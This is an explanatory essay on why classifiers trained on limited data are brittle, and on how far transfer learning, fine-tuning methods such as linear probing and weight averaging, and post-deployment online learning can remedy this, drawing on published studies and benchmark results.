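# Transfer learning and online learning as remedies for brittle classifiers trained on limited data

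## Why classifiers trained on limited data fail, and the two proposed remedies

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into wanted and unwanted, and a self-driving car's vision system sorts the things in front of it into cars, cyclists, stop signs and so on. Most modern classifiers come from machine learning. Engineers collect examples labeled with the right answer and let an algorithm adjust the program until its answers match, instead of writing the rules by hand. If the examples are few, or all come from similar circumstances, the classifier can do very well in testing but badly in use. Engineers call such a classifier brittle. Two common remedies are transfer learning, which starts from a model that has already learned from a much larger dataset, and online learning, which keeps updating the classifier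 on new data once it is in use.

### How a good average hides failures

Mathematically, a classifier is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its weights, of which a large neural network has millions or billions. Given an input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ scores how wrong the model's answer is. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples. In the notation of Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, that is

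$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i; \theta), y_i)$$

Engineers then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on examples they kept out of training. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that engineers almost always draw these examples at random from the same pool as the training examples. A good score therefore means that the classifier can handle examples like the ones it was trained on.

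The training loss and the test score are both averages, so they can hide poor performance on rare inputs. Suppose common situations make up 80% of a road classifier's inputs, and it gets 99% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%, even though it fails on two in five unusual cases. If a single category makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, getting every instance wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the problem to statistical learning itself, which tends to trade away accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and concludes that machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly for that reason.

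*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that a targeting algorithm reputed to be right 90% of the time was actually right perhaps 25% of the time. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes such failures to training data with too many images of one type or from one vantage point, and too few from other distances and conditions.

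### What "brittle" means

Lohn notes that a brittle component is usually defined as one that works well within certain bounds and breaks readily outside them, but he doubts both parts of this definition.

Whether a classifier works well depends on the standard. In 2020, the best models ranked the correct label first for somewhat under 90% of the photographs in ImageNet, the standard test collection for image classifiers. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the least demanding failure rate he lists for aviation. In 2025, the National Academies drew the same contrast between 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a figure from a 2019 paper, and a common baseline of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems.

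As for breaking readily, Lohn took a thousand ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and covering parts of the picture, at ten levels of severity. He then ran five widely used networks on the results without retraining them. Accuracy dropped suddenly for some kinds of damage, but his overall reading is that it fell off gradually. He found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. Its word error rate was 3.1% on one set of read newspaper text and 22.9% on Indian-accented English, which sounds like a collapse until one learns that human transcribers got 22.2% of the words wrong on the same recordings. (On noisy real-world recordings the humans did much better, at 11.8% against 21.6%.)

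Other changes seem to reduce performance more. The National Academies describe a robot whose success at grasping objects dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed, and a racing drone that beat a human champion but lost easily after the organisers altered the track slightly. Neither system is purely a classifier, but both suggest that how sharply performance falls depends on what has changed. Blur removes information for any viewer, but the robot failed with a new gripper even though that change removed none.

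### Rare categories, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

A road classifier trained on thousands of cars and two horse-drawn carts may well label a third cart a car. Researchers call a class with few examples, such as "cart", a tail class, and one with many, such as "car", a head class. Rare cases also occur within common classes, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers have too often conflated the two kinds of rarity. Pedestrians and bicycles are both common on roads, for example, but a person walking a bicycle across a dark road is rare. In 2018 a self-driving Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was doing this. According to the National Academies' account, the crash investigation found that the software's classification had changed between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

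Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A common example is a classifier that was trained on stop signs in clear weather and must then recognize them in heavy snow. The National Academies list three causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions in which the system operates. They may come from a simulator that differs from the real world, since simulators are often used for situations too dangerous to stage. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a veterans' hospital adopts an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients. A change in the mix can lower accuracy even if no single input looks unfamiliar. If the unusual cases in the road example above go from 20% of inputs to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 91.2% to 83.4%, although the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of case as before.

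A shift can also expose a shortcut. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a cue that fails in photos of dogs in snow.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. In 2018 researchers put stickers on stop signs that made a vision model read them as speed limit signs, though they were still obviously stop signs to a human driver. Lohn treats such inputs as a special case of distribution shift, since they too lie outside the training data. He adds that an attacker, unlike a natural cause of shift such as snow, changes tactics to defeat the classifier, which matters a great deal for any remedy. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to performance under attack, because the attacker does not draw inputs at random. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not got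 much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for image classifiers under attack.

The three kinds of failure partly overlap. A brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that cannot answer "fish" when shown one because it has never encountered one. One can describe the fish as a category so rare that the training set held no examples, or as a shift in what people photograph.

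### Counting what a small dataset misses

Suppose a category makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs and engineers collect 20,000 training examples at random. On average they get 2 examples of the category. The chance of getting none at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

and the chance of getting exactly one is about 27%. For a single category one might shrug at this. But if there are 2,000 such categories, they make up 20% of all inputs between them. About 270 of the 2,000 will have no training example and another 540 or so will have just one. The categories with no example account for 2.7% of everything the classifier will meet, and those with a single example for a further 5.4%.

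Testing on a random set of 5,000 examples will not show which categories are weak, because the set contains half an example of each category on average and about 61% of the categories do not appear in it. Collecting more data in the same way helps slowly, since engineers would need a million training examples, fifty times what they started with, to average 100 per category.

These numbers are invented, but such long tails are common in real data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies fall off slowly. For "bird", these might be different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. In one of his examples there are 50,000 kinds of item, the frequency of the $i$-th most common is proportional to $1/i$, and the training set holds 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are then the only ones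 of their kind, and a learner that failed to fit them would have an accuracy about 7 percentage points below the best achievable. Feldman argues that the learner can't pick out which of these samples are worth fitting, because no algorithm can tell from a single example whether it belongs to a small but real group or is an outlier. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues still lists the confusion of rare examples with erroneous ones as an open problem.

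In Feldman's account, the main obstacle to predicting well on rare and atypical inputs is a shortage of examples, rather than the small weight of those cases in the average loss. The difference affects which remedies make sense. If low weight were the only problem, engineers could increase it. The National Academies recommend something like this, called cost-sensitive learning, for situations where errors do more harm. But large networks typically already fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, including rare ones, even where they get only 50 to 80% of test examples right. Reweighting also can't help with a category that has no examples, so the data have to come from somewhere else.

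### Starting from a pretrained model

One remedy is to draw on other people's data through transfer learning, which uses what a model learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. The model is first pretrained, meaning trained on a large general dataset, and then adapted to the task at hand. This should help because a neural network's early and middle layers turn an image into features, which are numbers that respond to things like edges, textures, wheels or fur, and its final layer turns those features into a category. If a pretrained model already has features for horses and wheels, it may learn much more from two pictures of a horse-drawn cart than a network that starts from random weights would.

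There are several ways to use a pretrained model, and they differ mainly in how much of it changes:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on task data. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and lightweight fine-tuning changes a small share of them.
- A linear probe is a new final layer on top of a model whose other weights stay fixed. For ten categories and 2,048 features that means learning about 20,000 weights, against some 25 million in the whole of a common network such as ResNet-50.
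- Zero-shot classification uses no task-specific training examples. The user describes the classes in words, and the model picks the description that best fits the input.
- In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged, but the user puts a few labelled examples into the prompt, and the model takes them into account when it answers.

Lohn uses "transfer learning" only for cases where the inputs stay similar and the outputs change. He uses "domain adaptation" for cases where the outputs stay the same and the inputs change, as when developers train a pedestrian detector on video game footage and then use it on real streets. Many other writers call both "transfer learning".

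Much of the advocacy for transfer learning comes from people who expect to be short of data. Defense One's *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI* (2023), an article on military uses, reports that Husanjot Chahal and Helen Toner, analysts at CSET, argued for it in *Scientific American* as a way to get by with less data. The DAF AI Accelerator's *Few-Shot and Continual Learning*, a project of the US Air Force and MIT, proposes transfer learning for robotics, computer vision and language processing where labelled examples are scarce or expensive.

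Some researchers hope transfer learning will make classifiers more robust as well as save resources. Lohn reports other researchers' preliminary suggestion that pretrained models handle unfamiliar inputs better. Later literature measures this as effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is under a shift in the data than models trained from scratch that have the same ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) proposed transfer learning as a defence against attacks. The source model has already undergone adversarial training, in which it learns from inputs altered at each step to raise its error as much as possible within a set limit. The new classifier is supposed to inherit the source model's resistance without repeating that training.

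For safety-critical systems such as vehicles and medical devices, the National Academies see promise in fine-tuning foundation models, very large models pretrained on immense datasets. But they judged that the performance of these models did not yet meet safety standards, and that the models' size makes it nearly impossible to trace an error to its cause. They leave to future research whether training on huge collections of unrelated images makes a system better at noticing novel objects.

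### Learning after deployment

The other source of data is the setting where the classifier is used. Developers usually train a model, test it, save it and leave its weights fixed. Proposals to keep updating the weights are often called "online learning", but that term covers at least four different practices.

| Practice | What the model learns from | When the weights change |
| --- | --- | --- |
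| Online learning (strict sense) | One example after another; the model must predict before it gets each label | After each example |
| Continual learning | A changing sequence of data or tasks, with earlier abilities to preserve | Whenever a new batch or task arrives |
| Periodic retraining | A stock of labelled data, old and new together | At intervals, usually with a round of testing before release |
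| Test-time adaptation | Incoming inputs without labels | During use |

Online learning in the strict sense has a mathematical theory in which performance is measured by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight. Continual learning is more of an engineering problem. Its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, where a network sharply loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data.

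Suppose the road classifier encounters snow for the first time. Under periodic retraining, engineers would collect and label snowy images over the winter and release a new version in spring. A test-time adaptation method would start adjusting on the first snowy morning, for instance by recalibrating the network to the brighter, flatter images, but without feedback on which of its answers were wrong. Strict online learning would also start that morning, but it needs the right answer after each prediction. A system that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can observe the answer within seconds, while a system that names objects needs a person to check its predictions.

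In safety engineering, the main proposal is a form of periodic retraining. The National Academies hold that any system working in an open world, where new kinds of object keep appearing, needs an "outer loop" to handle them. For example, the system must detect when a vehicle is of a new type. Engineers then collect training and test data for that type, retrain the perception system and change the control software to match. The National Academies also want research on methods that combine robustness with real-time adaptation, because a single model built to withstand every possible shift may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

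Faster updates matter to military researchers because they cannot collect data from a battlefield in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Future Army Applications*, Fossaceca and Young survey work at the US Army Research Laboratory, including online methods, for ground robots in unexplored and contested places where data are sparse. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) applies online learning to adversarial attacks, using a type of network that learns from a stream by adding and adjusting categories. Online adversarial training crafts attacks against the current model, whereas the attacks used in offline training can become outdated because they target an earlier version than the one deployed.

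### The argument in five steps

Put together, the two remedies amount to an argument that a classifier built on limited data need not stay brittle. Few of its proponents spell it out in full, but it needs all of the following:

1. The failures come from missing data. The classifier goes wrong on rare categories, in unfamiliar conditions and under attack because its training set held too few examples of such inputs, or none.
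2. Pretraining supplies much of what is missing.
3. Deployment supplies the rest, and does so in time.
4. Somebody or something can recognise the failures in deployment and give them correct labels.
5. Engineers can update the model on those examples without doing new damage, even when opponents shape some of the data.

Transfer learning by itself needs only steps 1 and 2. A case for online learning has to establish steps 3, 4 and 5 together, because online learning is of little use unless rare inputs arrive promptly, someone notices the classifier's errors on them, and the updates correct those errors without breaking something else.

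What counts as "in time" in step 3 depends on how many inputs the classifier processes and how serious its errors are. A fleet of cars that processes a million images a day will see about a hundred examples a day of a 1-in-10,000 category, while a clinic that reads a hundred scans a day will wait a hundred days, on average, for its next example. Getting the first few examples wrong is acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a car that meets a pedestrian with a bicycle.

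Step 5 includes opponents because learning from deployment gives them a second way to attack. Against a frozen classifier, an attacker can only craft inputs that it gets wrong. If the classifier keeps learning, an attacker can also try data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to make the resulting model fail. For example, a spammer could open a few hundred accounts, send messages to them and mark every message as wanted mail.

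## What pretraining carries over, and which shifts it helps with

Step 2 of the argument is that pretraining supplies much of what a small training set lacks. A pretrained model provides features rather than the missing examples, and how well those features make up for the missing examples depends on why the classifier would otherwise fail.

### Why shared features reduce the data a task needs

Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers and the right output is a weighted sum of them. A learner starting from scratch has to estimate $d$ weights. Now suppose the output depends on only $k$ combinations of those numbers, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and many other tasks depend on the same combinations. If we already know them from the other tasks, the learner has to estimate only $k$ weights.

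Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, turn this intuition into a bound. They assume $T$ source tasks with $n_1$ examples each and a target task with only $n_2$. In every task $t$, the output is

$$y = w_t^\top B^\top x + \text{noise}$$

where $B$ is a $d \times k$ matrix that computes the shared features and $w_t$ holds the $k$ weights peculiar to that task. The learner fits $B$ on all the source data together, then freezes it and fits a new $w$ on the target data, which amounts to a linear probe. Its excess error on the target task, meaning its squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor, is at most of the order of

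$$\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2} \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{d}{n_2}$$

for a learner that ignores the source tasks. The first term is the cost of estimating the $dk$ entries of $B$ from the pooled source data, and the second is the cost of estimating the last $k$ weights. With 10,000 input numbers, 100 features, 1,000 target examples, and 1,000 source tasks of 100,000 examples each, the terms come to 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, against 10 without the source tasks. Leaving constants aside, a learner without the features would need about 91,000 target examples to do as well.

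The assumptions are demanding. All the tasks, including the target, must depend on the same features. The source inputs must vary in every direction that the target inputs do, and the bound worsens in proportion to how thinly they cover those directions. The source tasks must also differ enough that together they use all $k$ features. For example, a model trained on a thousand tasks that only require telling wheels from other things would learn very little about fur.

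Even when all of this holds, the bound applies only to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the target task's examples. It gives good reason to expect pretraining to help when data is scarce, but no guarantee about inputs unlike any in the target data, which are the ones a brittle classifier gets wrong.

### An early dispute over whether pretraining adds accuracy

In 2018 most researchers working on object detection started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested how much this helped. They trained detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the objects and placing the boxes correctly. On a typical training schedule, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and one that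 started from random weights scored 36.8. But when both trained for three times as long, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the other 41.3.

They then cut the training set down:

| COCO training images | Pretrained on ImageNet | Random starting weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

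With 10,000 or more training images, pretraining only saved time. It began to matter a lot somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. The researchers had chosen the training settings for the smaller runs to suit the pretrained detector, but a separate search for better settings at 1,000 images only raised the score of the detector trained from scratch to 5.4. That detector fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did, so its problem was overfitting.

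Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that ImageNet pretraining was a workaround for a lack of target data and computing power, and that collecting more target data was often the better investment. This is a reason not to pretrain out of habit, but it does much less to weaken the case for transfer learning on limited data, because pretraining did better than training from scratch when the training sets were small. We would expect this pattern from Du and colleagues' bound, since the gap between $d/n_2$ and $k/n_2$ shrinks as $n_2$ grows.

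It is harder to say how much data is enough to train without pretraining. About 15,000 training images were too few on PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset. The detector with random starting weights plateaued at 77.6, while the pretrained one reached 82.7. VOC images contain 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO, and cover 20 categories rather than 80. He and colleagues suspect that having fewer objects and categories hurts in much the same way as having fewer images.

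All of these scores come from test images much like the training images, so they leave open whether pretraining helps under a distribution shift.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A model that classifies ordinary photographs more accurately will usually do better on sketches and blurry photographs too. Researchers need to subtract this effect to find out whether pretraining makes a model more robust, and not just more accurate in general.

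They can do so because of a regularity. If one plots many models trained from scratch on the same data, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under some shift on the vertical axis, then for many shifts the points lie close to a line (after a rescaling of both axes). Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write it as

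$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f))$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\beta$ is the line's prediction. Suppose that models trained from scratch with 80% accuracy on ImageNet tend to get 60% on a set of sketches. A pretrained model that gets 80% and 70% then has an effective robustness of 10 points. One that gets 85% and 66% has none, if 66% is what the line predicts for a model with 85%.

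*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models under changes such as snow or a cartoon style, applied at increasing strengths. It found that larger models were more robust, but attributed part of the gain to their higher ordinary accuracy. It also found that the ranking of models under some shifts depended on how strong the shift was.

A poor model can score well on effective robustness. Users ultimately care about how many inputs the classifier gets right, so papers should always report in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy alongside it.

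Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, applied the measure to 55 models that other developers had pretrained on various datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same categories, some of the pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in imitation of the original, none of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points, including the largest, which had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

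The same pretrained models helped a great deal with one shift but hardly at all with another, and size alone did not eliminate this difference.

### What training leaves untouched

To explain the difference, Cohen-Wang and colleagues start with the simplest kind of classifier, logistic regression. It computes a score $w^\top x$ and assigns the input to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, training minimises

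$$L_{\text{ref}}(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top x}\right)$$

They make two assumptions. One is that the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ of the space of possible inputs, which is a way of saying that some things never vary in the training data. The other is that the loss has a minimum. Then gradient descent, with a suitable step size, ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

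Here $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. The second term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to every training input.

This is because the gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number, so every step of gradient descent moves the weights within $W_{\text{ref}}$ and can't change their component orthogonal to it. The loss has exactly one minimum within $W_{\text{ref}}$, and training reaches it from any starting weights.

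Suppose each input is two numbers, and the second is zero in all of the training data. The second number might measure something that shows up only at night, while all the training photographs were taken in daytime. Pretraining supplies initial weights of (0.3, 2), and a first weight of 1.5 fits the training data best. Training changes the first weight to 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the final weights are (1.5, 2). A model that starts with both weights at zero ends at (1.5, 0).

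On the night-time input (−0.5, 1), the pretrained model computes 1.5 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = 1.25 and the other computes −0.75, so they put the input in opposite classes. Pretraining doesn't change the output for inputs like the training data. On the daytime input (−0.5, 0), for example, both models compute −0.75.

The theorem shows where pretraining can help or hurt, but not that the pretrained model is right about the night. If the 2 reflects a bias in the pretraining data, the model that started from zero may do better.

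The theorem also covers only linear models, and it assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes training data that the classifier can separate perfectly. Large networks usually fit nearly all of their training examples, and they learn their features as well as the final weights. For real classifiers, the theorem therefore suggests a hypothesis that needs experimental support.

### Shifts inside and outside the support of the training data

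Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining helps only with inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. They call a shift "out-of-support" if it introduces such inputs and "in-support" if it doesn't. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If most of the cats to be classified after deployment are outdoors, the shift is in-support, because the training set had some outdoor cats. If all the training photographs were taken in daytime and the classifier has to work at night, the shift is out-of-support.

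They tested this by altering ImageNet in four ways, two for each kind of shift:

| Change | Training images | Shifted images | Kind of shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label frequency | 500 classes supply 20% of images, the other 500 supply 80% | Proportions reversed | In-support |
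| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They used several methods to fine-tune two pretrained models of the same architecture on each version. The models had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none to the misleading tint or the change in label frequencies.

The result held when the researchers varied the strength of the misleading tint, except that pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Their explanation is that randomly tinted images were then so scarce in training that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that a pretrained model can generalise better from the few that remained. The boundary between the two kinds of shift is therefore gradual, and a sufficiently rare combination counts as almost new. This matters for rare categories,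 which often have only a few examples.

Natural shifts are harder to classify because a set of sketches includes some that look nearly like photographs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell the original images from the shifted ones, then used its output to split each shifted dataset into images that resembled ImageNet and images that didn't. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that didn't resemble ImageNet. This remained true after adjusting for the greater difficulty of those images. However, the comparison relies on small samples of images that did resemble ImageNet, only 162 of nearly 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

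ImageNet-V2 fits the hypothesis less well. The method put 8,080 of its 10,000 images in the unfamiliar group, yet the pretrained models had very little effective robustness on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photographs look much like the originals and are simply harder to classify. If so, pretraining helps with images outside the support only when their unfamiliarity is what causes the errors.

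### When the training data are biased rather than missing

The misleading tint is a shortcut, like the snow in the earlier example of bears and dogs. The training set contains the information needed to classify correctly, but fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to use the easier cue, as training from scratch would.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how much this can matter with CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair. In the collection, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can lean on gender and still do well on average. The researchers measured accuracy on each combination of gender and hair colour and took the worst. Models trained from scratch on CelebA did very badly by this standard, and a fine-tuned CLIP model had hardly any effective robustness compared with them. (CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to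 match images with their captions.)

They then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on 64 images, made up of photographs of women and a copy of each in which software had changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse, so that the two classes differed only in hair. This classifier kept a high overall accuracy and was far more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though its fine-tuning images included no men. Models trained from scratch on such image pairs also became more robust, but needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy.

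The figure of 64 slightly understates how much data the method used, because the researchers chose their training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Somebody with only 64 images could not do that. Still, a simpler set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

This casts doubt on step 1, which attributes the failures to missing data. Blond men are rare in CelebA, but the classifier improved on its weakest group without more photographs of them. Removing all the men and most of the women was enough, because it also removed the misleading cue. Some failures come from what the training data contain, and for these a larger pretrained model is the wrong remedy. A modest effort to balance the task data may help more.

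Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with a method that retrains the final layer on data balanced by region. They tested the combination on a set of satellite images, where the classifier had to handle both later years and underrepresented regions. Each method helped by itself, mostly on different images, and using both helped most.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports tests of ordinary classifiers of different sizes on several datasets with shifts. Size made no difference on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, or on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. On satellite images, increasing the network from 50 to 101 layers helped, but adding more did not. These experiments did not vary the amount of pretraining data, so they don't show whether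 more of it would help.

### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

In the logistic regression example, the pretrained model worked at night because training never changed one of its weights. In a network with more than one layer, the same mechanism can do harm. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a two-dimensional example that can be worked through with numbers.

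Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. The final layer only has to learn to multiply this feature by 2. Even if $x_2$ is always zero in the task data, a linear probe learns the factor of 2 and then gives the correct output for every input, including those with a nonzero $x_2$.

Full fine-tuning adjusts the final layer's weight $v$ and the feature's weight $b$ on $x_1$ at the same time. Say $v$ starts at 0 and $b$ at 1. Fitting the data requires $v \times b = 2$, and gradient descent raises both weights until they reach it. With very small steps, $v^2 - b^2$ stays at its initial value of −1, so training stops at about $v = 1.25$ and $b = 1.60$. The feature's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, because no training example changed it. The network now fits the task data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because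 the final layer has adapted to a feature that changed in one direction and stayed the same in the other.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the final layer starts from random values or zero, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early can't bring it below that level.

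The proof also points to a remedy. If $v$ had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct and $b$ would have stayed at 1. So engineers can train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifts, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Data like the task data (average) | Shifted data (average) | Sketches to other kinds of image | CIFAR-10 to a near copy |
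| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning did worse than the plain probe on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and a near copy of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In both, the shifted images closely resemble the originals. Fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because less in them is worth preserving.

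Even with its stopping point and learning rate chosen on the shifted test data, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, while a probe chosen in the same way reached 67.1%.

The measurements inside the networks support the theory less clearly. In the linear theory, fine-tuning doesn't move features outside the training directions. On one set of animal photographs, it moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a difference that fits the theory but is small. Probing before fine-tuning cut both movements to about a twentieth, which is more convincing evidence.

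### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found another fix, for models that can already classify without any fine-tuning. They fine-tune the model as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. For a large CLIP model, they measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it:

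| Model | ImageNet | Average over five shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten points but lowered it under distribution shift by nearly five. The averaged model was more accurate than either of the two models it combined, both on ImageNet and under shift, and it takes no more compute to run than either one.

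This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights gives a network no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot model's weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, averaging the weights was the same as averaging the outputs. In that setting, the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so the average could rely more on whichever model was more likely to be right.

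In a side result, fine-tuning with two learning rates produced models whose ImageNet accuracies differed by 0.3 points but whose accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. An engineer without shifted test data could not have told which model to deploy.

Neither fix works the same way on biased data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that probing first gave no extra effective robustness on their in-support shifts. They expect averaging to help more there, since the zero-shot model has never seen the biased task data, but the benefit would come from relying less on those data.

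### Whether larger pretrained models change the picture

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that one important family of models was easy to damage by fine-tuning, despite pretraining on large datasets. For each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, they fine-tuned a model on that version and tested it on the other seven.

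Before this fine-tuning, models pretrained on more data were generally more robust. A model pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, classified 55.4% of ImageNet Sketch correctly, against 28.0% for one trained only on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on the small datasets, the LAION-2B model's robustness fell below that of models pretrained on far less data. The same happened with a 400-million-image version of LAION but not with a 100-million-image one. Models pretrained on labelled images did not collapse like this, so the cause may be how CLIP models learn as well as the amount of pretraining data.

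The older methods still worked in these tests. For the model pretrained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 1.3 points, training a linear probe before fine-tuning raised it by 2.3, and averaging weights raised it by 3.6. An average of four models, two of them fine-tuned with methods meant to prevent forgetting, gave the largest gain, 3.9 points. For the LAION-2B models, a plain linear probe worked best.

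Progress on fine-tuning methods since then looks incremental. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports 82.9% on ImageNet for a mid-sized CLIP model and the highest average accuracy under shift of the methods it compares, but its lead over weight averaging is 0.2 points. Weight averaging has also spread beyond images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late versions of a language model during fine-tuning, to keep the variety of the early version's answers and the accuracy of the later one's.

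Much of this evidence comes from ViT-B/16, a CLIP architecture that is small by 2026 standards, and much larger models may behave differently. Still, the results of Hwang and colleagues give someone with a few hundred labelled images a reason to try a linear probe on a strong pretrained model before fine-tuning all of it, and to compare the two on images from outside the training conditions.

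## Whether pretraining helps on rare categories

The evidence that transfer learning helps with rare categories is strong when a category is rare only in the task data, and much weaker when it is also rare in the pretraining data. A road dataset may have only two photographs of horse-drawn carts, but the web has a great many with captions, so a model pretrained on web images probably already has useful features for carts. For a snake that few people have ever photographed, the pretraining data may have almost as little as the task data, which leaves little to transfer.

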